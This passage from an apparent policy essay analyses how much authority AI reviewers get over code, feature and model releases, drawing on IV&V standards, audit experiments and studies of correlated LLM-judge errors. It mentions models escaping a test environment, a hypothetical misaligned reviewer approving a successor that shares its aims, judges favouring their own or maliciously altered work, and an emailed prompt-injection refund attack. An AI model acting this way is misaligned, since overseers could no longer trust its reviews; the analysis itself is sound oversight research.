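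PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, has adopted a version of the system. In its May 2026 plan, PyTorch (2026) promised to keep its standard for accepting code and to limit AI approvals to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the files concerned. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that GreenLight now lets an AI reviewer approve maintainers' own pull requests. Restricting this to trusted authors is sensible, but maintainers have approval rights mainly so that they can check other people's work. When they submit their own code, GreenLight can replace review by a second person.

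The web hosting company Vercel uses an AI agent to sort code changes by risk and let the low-risk ones through without human review, according to its article *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Vercel had noticed that people approved many changes without leaving a comment. It tuned the agent to err towards labelling changes high-risk, because a false alarm only sends a change to a person, while a dangerous change labelled low-risk goes live without anyone reading it.

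### Product features and model releases

In May 2025 NPR reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 percent of its privacy and social risk assessments. Until then, human assessors had to clear changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they reached users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

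Meta responded that it automated only low-risk decisions and relied on human experts for new or complicated ones. Its statement doesn't specify who decides whether a launch is low-risk. If that depends on a product team's answers to a questionnaire, the team largely controls whether a human expert sees its feature, and it will not report a risk it doesn't recognise. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for those roles, so fewer people remain to review the complicated cases.

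AI reviewers still only comment on whole models and cannot block their release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, at the time its most capable model, review the alignment assessment of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, and published the review in the system card, the report that accompanies a release. In August, Mythos 5 reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report on the same terms. It had private access and its criticism was published, but it had no power to stop anything. In both cases the model was reviewing a document. An assessment can accurately describe a dangerous model, so a favourable review of the assessment is no argument for releasing the model. If Anthropic wanted to make such reviews binding, it would have to ask instead whether the evidence is good enough to justify the release.

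### The power to approve and the power to block

Most of these systems, then, have the power to approve, meaning they can let a deployment go ahead without the human check it would otherwise have had. An AI reviewer with the power to block adds a machine check, since it can stop a deployment that people would otherwise have let through. News reports tend to describe both powers the same way, as giving AI authority over releases.

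Whether an AI reviewer adds or removes a check can depend on what it replaced. Auto-review removed a human check for Codex users who had been approving each request by hand, but it added a check for those who had switched the restrictions off.

The two powers also require different levels of accuracy. Suppose 1,000 changes include 20 unsafe ones, and human reviewers catch 70 percent of those. The table shows how many unsafe changes get through if the AI reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the humans'.

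| Arrangement | AI catches 50 percent | AI catches 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Human review only | 6 | 6 |
| AI approves, no human review | 10 | 2 |
| Human review, and AI may block | 3 | 0.6 |

Replacing the human reviewers with the weaker AI reviewer makes things worse, but keeping them and letting the AI block changes as well halves the number of unsafe changes deployed. An organisation can therefore let a mediocre AI reviewer block changes long before it would be wise to let it approve any. If the reviewer also refuses 5 percent of the 980 safe changes, 49 authors have to wait or appeal, and the reduction in unsafe changes has to justify these false blocks.

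The benefit also depends on the humans reviewing as carefully as before. If they relax because the AI is also checking, and their catch rate falls from 70 to 40 percent, then 20 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6 unsafe changes get past both them and the weaker AI reviewer, as many as with human review alone. The benefit also shrinks if the AI and the humans tend to miss the same unsafe changes.

Triage is a less obvious form of approval, because each launch that an AI reviewer sorts as "routine" rather than "needs a person" loses its human check. An organisation that doesn't trust an AI to approve a class of launches should not let it sort them either. RADAR's fixed exclusions avoid this problem for the most sensitive code, since they don't rely on a language model to identify files that fall under financial reporting law.

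### When handing over a decision beats asking for advice

A company can let a reviewer make a decision, or it can ask for the reviewer's opinion and decide for itself. The economist Wouter Dessein compared these options in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). In his model, a boss chooses between them when a subordinate is better informed but has somewhat different aims. Dessein found that delegating the decision is better unless the difference in aims is large compared with the boss's uncertainty.

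Advisers who want something different from the decision-maker have a motive to exaggerate. Suppose a head of product must choose how tightly to restrict a new feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and considers every level equally likely to be right. An AI reviewer knows the right level but always prefers one that is higher by b. The loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the right one. If the reviewer decides, it sets the level too high by b, so the loss is b².

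If the reviewer only advises, it will overstate the danger, the head will expect that and discount the advice, and precise numbers will stop being believable. Only rough categories survive. With b = 0.1, the most informative advice the head can trust is whether the right level lies below or above 0.3. The head then picks the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65, for an average loss of about 0.031. Delegation would have cost 0.01. More generally, if the advice can distinguish N categories, the head's average loss is

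1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

For two or more categories the second term alone is at least b², so in this example delegation is better whenever the advice is useful at all. Once b reaches 0.25 the advice is useless, and a head who decides without it loses 1/12 on average. Delegation is still better until b is about 0.29, when the reviewer's aims become so different from the head's that the head does better by guessing.

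This supports giving real authority to a reviewer that is a little too cautious, but the result applies best to graded decisions, such as how many users get a feature first or how large a refund an agent may issue. Many launch decisions are yes or no. If the head of product would follow a refusal anyway, advice and a block lead to the same outcome, and exaggeration does little extra damage. The case for a block in those decisions is that the head of product may want the launch more than the company should. Dessein's model leaves this out because it assumes the boss's interests are the ones that count, whereas a launch team under deadline is often the party that needs restraining.

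Dessein also found that a boss who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the two sides' aims are very far apart. This is because the subordinate proposes what will survive the veto instead of what is best. If developers train an AI reviewer on how often people override it, it could similarly learn to refuse only what those people already dislike. The result is still a poor argument against human overrides, because Dessein assumes the subordinate knows the truth, whereas an AI reviewer may be confident and wrong.

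### A procedure for assigning authority

An organisation can assign authority by going through its deployment decisions class by class, in this order:

1. **Existing check.** Write down who checks this class of decision now and what happens if they object. Without that, nobody can tell whether an AI reviewer would add a check or remove one.
2. **Severity.** Estimate the worst harm that a bad decision could plausibly cause, including harm to people outside the company.
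3. **Reversibility.** Work out how long the harm would go unnoticed, how quickly someone could withdraw the deployment, and how much damage would remain afterwards.
4. **Cost of delay.** Estimate what it costs to wait until a person has looked at a refusal. If the deployment fixes a danger, waiting has a safety cost as well.
5. **Accuracy.** Run the reviewer without authority on this class of decision and count both misses and false blocks. Results from another class don't carry over.
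6. **Authority.** Decide separately whether the reviewer may block and whether it may approve.

Whether an AI reviewer should have the power to block a decision depends mainly on how the harm H that a correct refusal prevents compares with the delay cost D of a mistaken one. If a fraction q of refusals are correct, blocking is worthwhile on average when qH exceeds (1 − q)D. Suppose an unsafe launch would cause $5 million of harm and a week's delay costs $50,000. Blocking is then worthwhile even if only about 1 refusal in 100 is correct. In practice, nobody would put up with such a reviewer for long, and people who see 99 false alarms will override the hundredth refusal too. A company should therefore require much better accuracy than the formula's minimum, but the calculation shows why severe harm justifies letting an imperfect reviewer block a launch.

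Letting an AI reviewer approve changes saves the cost of a human review, which is usually small. Suppose a human review costs $100, one change in 1,000 is unsafe, and the AI reviewer misses 10 percentage points more of the unsafe changes than a person would. Dropping the human review then saves $1 million per 10,000 changes but lets through one more unsafe change, so it is worthwhile only if that miss costs less than $1 million.

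These estimates will be rough, and for severe harms they may be little better than guesses, but they still lead to fairly clear defaults. When harm is small and easy to undo, an AI reviewer that has proved accurate may approve. When harm is severe or permanent, it may block but never approve alone. When delay is dangerous, a refusal should bring in a person within minutes or hours, since an open-ended hold could do more harm than the deployment. When there is too little evidence about accuracy, the reviewer should only advise, unless the possible harm is so grave that even a doubtful refusal justifies making a person decide.

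An organisation should also adjust authority according to the later track record. Meta's RADAR, for example, lands AI-written changes from a given set of instructions only if that set has gone 60 days without a production incident and has had few reverts and few human rejections. Sets that have caused incidents can lose this privilege permanently. Meta also caps the number of changes from each set per day. Caps address a weakness in any scheme based on severity, since a team can split a large, risky change into many small ones that each look harmless. An organisation should classify such changes by their combined effect.

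### A code change

The retailer with the refund assistant might make 300 code changes a week. Most are minor, such as correcting a sentence in a reply template. A bad change of this kind does little harm, an engineer can reverse it in minutes, and the company can soon collect enough cases to measure the reviewer's accuracy. An AI reviewer with a good record could approve these changes without a human, and it would send any it refused to a colleague of the engineer, as RADAR does.

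A change to the code that decides where refunds go belongs in a different class, even if it is one line long, because a stolen refund may be gone before anyone notices. A person should approve every change in this class, and the AI reviewer should also be able to block it. The company should define the class by file path, as Copilot's settings allow, so that the stricter rule applies even if the reviewer doesn't recognise a change as dangerous.

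An urgent security fix to the same code is a harder case. If thieves are already using the flaw, each hour of delay lets them take more money, but a hurried fix can introduce another flaw. The AI reviewer should keep its power to block the fix, but the retailer needs someone on call who can respond to a refusal immediately. The retailer could also switch off refunds in the meantime, which is often the quickest way to make waiting safe.

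### A feature for minors

Suppose a social app wants to suggest new contacts to users aged 13 to 15, and the suggestions could include adults. The worst harm is the sexual exploitation of a child. The company can switch the feature off in an hour, but it can't undo contact between an adult and a child that has already moved to another app. A limited trial helps less here than it would for other features, because if the app has 20 million users in that age group, even a 1 percent trial exposes 200,000 children. Waiting two weeks would lose the company some growth.

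The AI reviewer's accuracy is hard to measure here because serious harm is rare, families may report it months later or never, and the company may have launched only a handful of comparable features. Nobody can therefore show that the reviewer is good enough to approve this feature. It can still be useful for blocking the launch, since it might notice in the code that the age filter applies to search but not to suggestions. Its refusal should hold until a child-safety specialist outside the product team has decided whether the feature can launch.

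The same reasoning rules out AI triage here. A fixed rule should send any feature that minors can use to a human reviewer, regardless of questionnaire answers or risk scores. If Meta automated assessments of risks to young people, as it was apparently considering according to documents seen by NPR, a mistaken "low-risk" label could remove the only check by someone who knows the subject. An automated list of requirements would be a welcome addition to that check.

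### A frontier model release

Releasing a leading AI model is the decision that could do the most harm, and the one for which there is the least evidence about the reviewer. How far a release can be reversed depends on its form. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot recall the copies. Use inside the company needs a separate decision because models can do harm without a public release, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

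A company that releases six major models in a year learns very little from them about how reliable its reviewer is. Even if all six verdicts proved correct, the reviewer's true error rate could be as high as 39 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. With 720 correct verdicts on agent actions, the upper limit would be about 0.4 percent. Tests with deliberately flawed models can add evidence, but the planted flaws may not resemble the ones that matter. An AI reviewer should therefore have no power to approve a release, and its favourable opinion should not shorten any human review.

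A block is easier to defend. The reviewer can read far more test transcripts than a release committee can, and one unexplained attempt to escape a test environment may justify waiting. Delay is expensive for the company, but OpenAI survived holding back Astra and GPT-6.1. The block could last for a fixed period, say ten working days, while people outside the release team examine the evidence and decide whether to extend it. A time limit keeps a mistaken reviewer from stopping a release indefinitely. But a company in a hurry could wait out the period, so the release should need a signed human decision when it ends.

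A further objection to giving an AI this power is that the reviewer will often be an earlier model from the same company, judging the model that is about to replace it. A misaligned reviewer could block a safer successor or approve one that shares its aims. Allowing only temporary blocks limits the first danger, because people can examine the refusal and overrule it. If the reviewer approves a successor that shares its aims, there is no refusal to examine, which is another reason to require human approval for every frontier model.

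## Making the reviewer independent of the team it reviews

An AI reviewer's power to block deployment is of little use if the team it reviews can choose the reviewer's model, write its instructions or cut its budget. Engineers addressed the same problem with human checkers through independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a body separate from the developer checks the system. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need.

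### Three kinds of independence

The usual definition of independent verification and validation (IV&V) comes from IEEE 1012, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Annex C of the 2004 edition sets out three criteria for independence (IEEE, 2005).

Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in developing the software and form their own view of the problem and the proposed solution. They also use their own test tools. They may share a tool with the developers where a second version would cost too much, as with some simulators, but they must first check that the tool has no errors that could hide faults in the software.

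Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers. The reviewers choose which parts to examine, how and when. They report to the developers and the managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so nobody can divert it when development runs over.

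Many organisations relax one or more of these. IEEE describes five common forms:

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation reviews, often another company | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | The main contractor manages both development and review | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
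| Internal | The developer uses its own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff check that colleagues followed procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

According to IEEE, regulations generally require the classical form of independence where a failure could kill people or end a mission. The annex is guidance, so a developer can follow the standard and still choose a weaker form.

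The definition was still in Annex C of IEEE (2012). IEEE (2025), approved in November 2024, replaced the 2016 edition, and its keywords include independent V&V, artificial intelligence and machine learning.

The criteria protect reviewers from developers but not from their own superiors. Jen Gennai, who reportedly removed the recommendation against launching Bard, ran the Responsible Innovation group, not the Bard team. A rule against prior approval by developers would not have applied to her.

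### What NASA's reviewers can and cannot stop

*NASA’s Independent Verification and Validation Program* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014) traces the IV&V programme to the 1986 recommendations of the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster. In 1988 the National Research Council learned that the company that wrote the shuttle's software had also verified it, and recommended having people outside the shuttle programme verify it.

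The programme meets the technical criterion well. NASA's procedure for this work, *IVV 09-1* (2023), has reviewers build and maintain their own account of how each system should behave. *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's software handbook, bars any reviewer that belongs to a company associated with the developer.

The record on the managerial criterion is more mixed. NASA's *IV&V Organization* shows the programme's director reporting directly to the agency's Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance, who does not run missions. But the reviewers negotiate their plan with the project they are about to review, and NASA's safety authority must also agree to it. IEEE would have the reviewers choose alone. A 2003 audit, which SpaceNews published, also found that NASA had not given the reviewers a complete list of its software projects, so they could not recommend reviews of software they did not know about.

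NASA funds IV&V separately from the projects, which satisfies the financial criterion but doesn't guarantee enough money. In the 2014 fiscal year, the agency identified 17 projects that needed IV&V and could fund 13. SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* lists the four that went without, which included satellites for measuring soil moisture and ice. Under the current handbook, a project that needs IV&V but doesn't receive this funding must pay for the review itself or obtain a waiver. A project that pays for its own review may regain some of the influence that a separate budget is supposed to remove.

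The reviewers can't stop a project, however serious their findings. Under NASA's *SWE-179*, the project manager must respond to every issue they raise and track it until it is closed. The manager may fix the problem, defer the finding or reject it. This is close to a soft block, except that the manager must justify deferring or rejecting a finding in writing. The reviewers can recommend against moving to the next stage of development. Their director reports to the head of safety, who can object to a launch. In 2006, the head of safety objected to launching Discovery, and the administrator overruled the objection.

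A project has less freedom to avoid the review altogether. According to NASA's *SWE-223*, only the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance can approve an exemption. NASA is therefore strict about whether a review happens but fairly lenient about what follows from it. A company that copied the whole arrangement for its AI reviewer would get independent verdicts but would have to add the power to block deployment separately.

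### The Gujarat auditors

It is hard to tell from NASA's experience how much independence improves a review, because NASA picks its riskiest projects for independent verification and validation, and comparing them with the rest would be misleading. The best test comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, so the auditors depended for their income on the plants whose pollution they were supposed to report.

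In a study published in 2013 as *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for some plants and followed the results for two years. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, the study covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The other 233 were each assigned an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent agencies repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned a bonus for accuracy.

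Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59 percent did. The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the reduction came mainly from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement was probably not just a result of the experiment attracting more honest auditors.

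Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the comparison isolates the effect of the whole package, but it can't separate the effects of randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally and back-checking their work, which all began together. The bonus started a year later, so comparing the two years gives some idea of what it added. That comparison is weak because by the second year the auditors had also learned that someone might repeat their measurements. The experiment doesn't show that central payment works alone, so a company that only had a different department pay its reviewer would be going beyond the evidence.

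The auditors in Gujarat had no power to close a plant, but their reports went to a regulator that could punish violations. That threat gave the plants much more reason to clean up.

A team that chooses its own AI reviewer can end up with a lenient one, even if nobody is dishonest and the reviewer has no income to protect. Suppose a company has 200 launches a year, of which 10 are unsafe. Reviewer A refuses 9 of the unsafe launches and 6 of the safe ones, for 15 refusals. Reviewer B refuses 5 unsafe and 4 safe, for 9 refusals. A team that has tried both will probably prefer B, because it interrupts the team less and makes fewer mistaken refusals. The team can't easily see that B also passes 5 unsafe launches a year, while A passes 1. Having someone outside the team choose the reviewer removes this bias, provided they consider missed unsafe launches as well as complaints.

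Back-checks also carry over, and a small sample can reveal a bad reviewer. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) calculate how many checks are needed in a related scheme, in which auditors question researchers to test whether they understand the work that AI did for them. If a quarter of all items would fail, 17 random checks give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5 percent would fail, the same chance takes 90 checks. A company could recheck a random sample of its reviewer's approvals in the same way, though 90 careful human checks would be a lot of work for a retailer.

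### Effective challenge

US bank regulators have a broader test. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risks of the models banks use, for example to estimate loan losses. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them corrected. According to the guidance, this depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives improve when they are separate from the developers and their pay doesn't reward approval. Competence means the technical skill to find a model's flaws. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

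IEEE's three criteria mostly concern incentives. A reviewer can meet all three and still fail because they lack skill or because nobody has to listen to them. NASA's reviewers, for instance, have good incentives and considerable competence but limited influence. The bank guidance also treated independence as a means to an end, to be judged by what the reviewers do. Putting reviewers in a separate department proves little if they have never made anyone change a model.

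Regulators revised the guidance in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". That would exclude both a language model working as a safety reviewer and the AI product it reviews. Banks can still voluntarily apply the three conditions to an AI reviewer, and there is no obvious reason they would fit it less well than they fit a loan model.

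### Five decisions about an AI reviewer

IEEE wrote its criteria for human reviewers. For an AI reviewer, the equivalents of hiring, briefing and dismissing are mostly settings, and a company has to decide who controls each one.

IEEE's technical criterion excludes reviewers who helped build the system. A new session of the model that wrote the code doesn't remember writing it, but may well repeat the same errors when reviewing it. Someone outside the team should therefore pick the reviewing model in advance for a whole class of launches, so that nobody can choose a lenient model for a difficult case. IEEE lets reviewers skip qualification tests for off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use. A language model released last month has no such history, so the company should first test it on known cases.

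Small differences in the wording of an AI reviewer's instructions can reverse the burden of proof. "Refuse if you find a serious flaw" and "refuse unless the tests show that refunds reach the right customer" give the same verdict when the evidence is complete. When half the tests are missing, the first leads to approval and the second to refusal. A team that writes the instructions can choose the first wording, perhaps without realizing it. The team's documents can also act as instructions. A launch note saying that security has already cleared the payment code may sway the model, so the reviewer's instructions should require it to check such claims.

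**Selecting the evidence.** Suppose the support team has 400 test transcripts, of which 8 show the refund flaw. If the team chooses 100 to hand over, it may leave out all 8, deliberately or not. If someone else draws 100 at random, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one shows the flaw. Reading all 400 is better still, and an AI reviewer can usually do that. The company should connect the reviewer directly to the code and test logs and let the team add material but not remove any. The reviewer also needs a complete list of launches, which NASA's reviewers lacked in 2003. The most reliable source for that list is the deployment software, because every launch goes through it, while a team can forget to register one.

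A thorough review, with many transcripts and repeated tests, might cost $400 in computing where a quick one costs $20. If the team pays, it has a reason to choose the quick one, or to lower the setting that controls how long the model works on a problem. A central budget removes that reason, but it can run out, as NASA's did. The company should decide beforehand what happens then. It could delay the launch or have someone outside the team sign an exemption, but the review should not get shorter unless someone decides that it should.

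The power to retrain or replace the reviewer needs the most care because it has legitimate uses. Reviewers make mistakes, and suppliers withdraw old models. The team should be able to report a fault, but a separate office should decide whether to change anything, and should test the new version on past cases before using it. The change should apply only to later launches. If the reviewer wrongly refused the current launch, the proper remedy is an override, because it leaves the refusal on record, while replacing the reviewer until it agrees would erase the disagreement.

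The team and whoever decides on the launch should receive the verdict at the same time, in the reviewer's own words. IEEE's rule on simultaneous reporting requires something similar, and automating the delivery takes almost no effort.

### Two reviewers for the refund assistant

The retailer could run its reviewer in two ways. In the first, the support team runs it. The team lead picks the model that the engineers already use for coding, writes the instructions, pays from the team's cloud budget, and may change anything after a refusal. The reviewer can read the team's whole codebase and all 400 transcripts, although the lead can restrict its access.

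In the second arrangement, a risk office that reports to the finance director runs the reviewer. The office picks one model to review all launches, writes its instructions and pays for it from its own budget. Only the office may change the reviewer. However, the reviewer reads a launch pack that the support team puts together.

| Decision | Criterion | Team's reviewer | Office's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
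| Picking the model | Technical | Failed | Met |
| Writing the instructions | Technical and managerial | Failed | Met |
| Selecting the evidence | Technical and managerial | Failed | Failed |
| Paying for the computing | Financial | Failed | Met |
| Retraining or replacing the reviewer | Managerial | Failed | Met |

The office's reviewer may still miss the flaw, even though it looks much better. Suppose the team puts 100 transcripts in the launch pack but leaves out the tests with instructions hidden in emails, because it considers them the security department's job. The office's reviewer never sees the problem and passes the launch. The team's reviewer reads everything and refuses to pass it. With two days to go, the team lead decides that the attack is far-fetched, tells the reviewer to disregard attacks that need a malicious customer, and runs it again. This time the team's reviewer passes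 the launch, so the assistant goes live with the same flaw in both cases.

A review office outside the team can quickly get the information it lacks if it is given access to the code and test logs, but a reviewer who belongs to the team can't become independent until the team gives up control of the role.

The repaired version is independent of the support team but not of the retailer, which puts it somewhere between IEEE's classical and internal forms. This is probably good enough for a refund assistant, because the finance director doesn't want to pay fraudulent refunds. Releasing a frontier model requires at least some assessors from outside the company, because the whole company may gain from an early release, and the risk office, its budget and the reviewing model may all belong to it.

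### The knowledge that separation costs

The people who built a system usually know it best, and a separate reviewer may miss faults they would have spotted. IEEE accepts this, and its annex allows internal IV&V when no one has specified a degree of independence and the staff's existing knowledge is worth more than objectivity.

Whether an insider or an outsider makes the better reviewer depends on how much the insider holds back. In an invented example, an insider notices 90 percent of serious faults, while an outsider notices 70 percent and reports them all. If pressure from colleagues makes the insider drop a third of their findings, only 60 percent of the faults reach the decision-maker, and the outsider is the better choice. If the insider drops a tenth, 81 percent get through and the insider is better. The two are equal when the insider drops about 22 percent. In Gujarat, auditors under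 the old system reported particulate violations at about an eighth of the true rate, so any extra knowledge they had of the plants was of little use to the regulator. Insiders at a software company with a healthy culture might drop well under 22 percent of their findings, but the company would have trouble proving it.

An AI reviewer can avoid much of this trade-off. Keeping it outside the team's control need not limit what it reads. A person who joins a review office may need weeks to learn a large system, but a model can read the design documents, the code and the history of past incidents each time it reviews a launch.

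Organisations that rely on human reviewers also try to narrow the gap between what reviewers and developers know. NASA's procedure encourages technical exchange with the developers, and its handbook advises reviewers to work in step with development, because faults cost more to fix later. Bodkin and colleagues propose training auditors much as a company trains new technical staff, and giving them access to source code and internal documents. They would also rotate the auditors and keep them from auditing work in which they had a meaningful role. NASA also argues that independent reviewers challenge the developers' work more objectively and so can find new problems. This is the agency's opinion of its own methods, but it is a reminder that familiarity with a system can make reviewers miss some faults even as it helps them find others.

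An engineer on the support team may know something that isn't in any document, such as that the test environment sometimes sends real refunds. The office should therefore let the team answer the reviewer's questions and add explanations, in a record that the decision-maker can read and the team can't later edit. The team can also run its own reviewer from the first week of the project, when faults are easy to fix. The 2011 bank guidance similarly allowed developers to do some of the validation work if an independent party examined it critically.

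However, the office should keep some of its test cases private. If the team had an exact copy of the office's reviewer and all its tests, the team could adjust the refund assistant until it passed those tests without learning anything about the emails a real thief might send.

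## Choosing a model that does not share the blind spots of what it reviews

Even if the retailer's risk office chooses the reviewing model, writes its instructions and pays for it, the review may do little more than repeat the support team's own opinion. If the team's engineers wrote the refund code with the same model, it may miss its own mistakes when reviewing that code. Using a different model only partly solves this, because developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, and the models make many of the same mistakes.

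### What shared errors cost

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of unsafe deployments, and a launch goes ahead only if both pass it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each reviewer and r is the correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for reviewers that miss exactly the same cases. With r = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5 percent. Out of 1,000 unsafe deployments, 55 get through instead of 10. The second reviewer still catches nearly half of what the first one missed, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to catch nine tenths.

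The formula also applies when one model checks another's work. A coding model might introduce a flaw in 10 percent of changes, and its reviewer might be liable to overlook a flaw in 10 percent of changes. Then 1 percent of all changes go live with a flaw if the two errors are independent, and 5.5 percent do if their correlation is 0.5.

### How alike the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rates were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did accurate models from different developers. On Helm, sharing a developer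 added about 2 percentage points of agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. On the other leaderboard, the two effects were closer in size.

The 60 percent figure can't be used in the formula above, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. It still shows that the models' errors have common causes.

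Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what this does to a model acting as a judge. They measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. In its simplest form the measure works like this: two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If the real figure is 91 percent, they have covered half the distance from 82 to 100, so their similarity is 0.5. (The full version also considers whether the wrong answers match and how confident the models are.)

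Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for how accurate those models were. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

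These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less able. Answering exam questions also differs from reviewing. A model may spot a mistake that it would have made itself, since checking work is often easier than doing it.

A figure that does fit the formula comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers classified how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and found an average correlation between two models' errors of 0.39. For two reviewers that each miss 10 percent, that would mean 4.5 percent missed by both. A standard formula from survey sampling converts the correlation into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

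k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

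Choosing a model from a different developer helped only a little. Two models from the same developer correlated at about 0.44, and two from different developers at 0.39. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences that people also disagreed about. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the correlation was 0.44 on another test with definite answers. Kohli warns that results may differ for code review, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for safety reviews of real launches. Until someone does, it is more sensible to assume a correlation of 0.4 than zero.

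However, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge set-ups and found that the choice of model caused most of the differences between them. Two set-ups that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5 percent of ambiguous items. A different model can therefore offer a second opinion in unclear cases, although the disagreement doesn't show which model is right.

### Favouritism towards a model's own work

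Blind spots and favouritism need different tests and remedies. A reviewer with a blind spot doesn't see the flaw, while one with a favourite may see it but score it more gently, or miss it when they would have seen it in someone else's work.

Anthropic often uses Claude models to grade the behaviour of other Claude models, so favouritism could distort its safety evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test for this favouritism. A small Claude model produced artificial transcripts of an agent at work, in some of which the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Other Claude models scored the transcripts for safety after reading that either Claude or another leading model had written them.

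Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably better scores to transcripts it believed were Claude's, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview it was less than 0.1 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trend toward less favouritism in newer models is encouraging but uneven. Sonnet 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet it showed noticeable favouritism in three of the test's four variants, so a company should test the exact model it plans to use.

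Anthropic's test relied on a sentence naming the author. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that such sentences have little effect and that the layout of the conversation matters much more. They had ten models rate code and computer actions, either in the conversation where the model had just produced them or in a new one that presented them as coming from a user.

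When models rated code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch outscored a randomly chosen broken one 99 percent of the time. When a model wrote and rated its code in the same reply, this fell to 89 percent. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed a hidden malicious instruction. Giving one model more time to reason did not consistently help. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem, because a judge that was lenient on its own code still scored 99 percent on code from another model.

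The tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown. The remedy is easy regardless, so the company should run each review in a new conversation and present the work as outside material. This removes most of the leniency but does not correct shared blind spots.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

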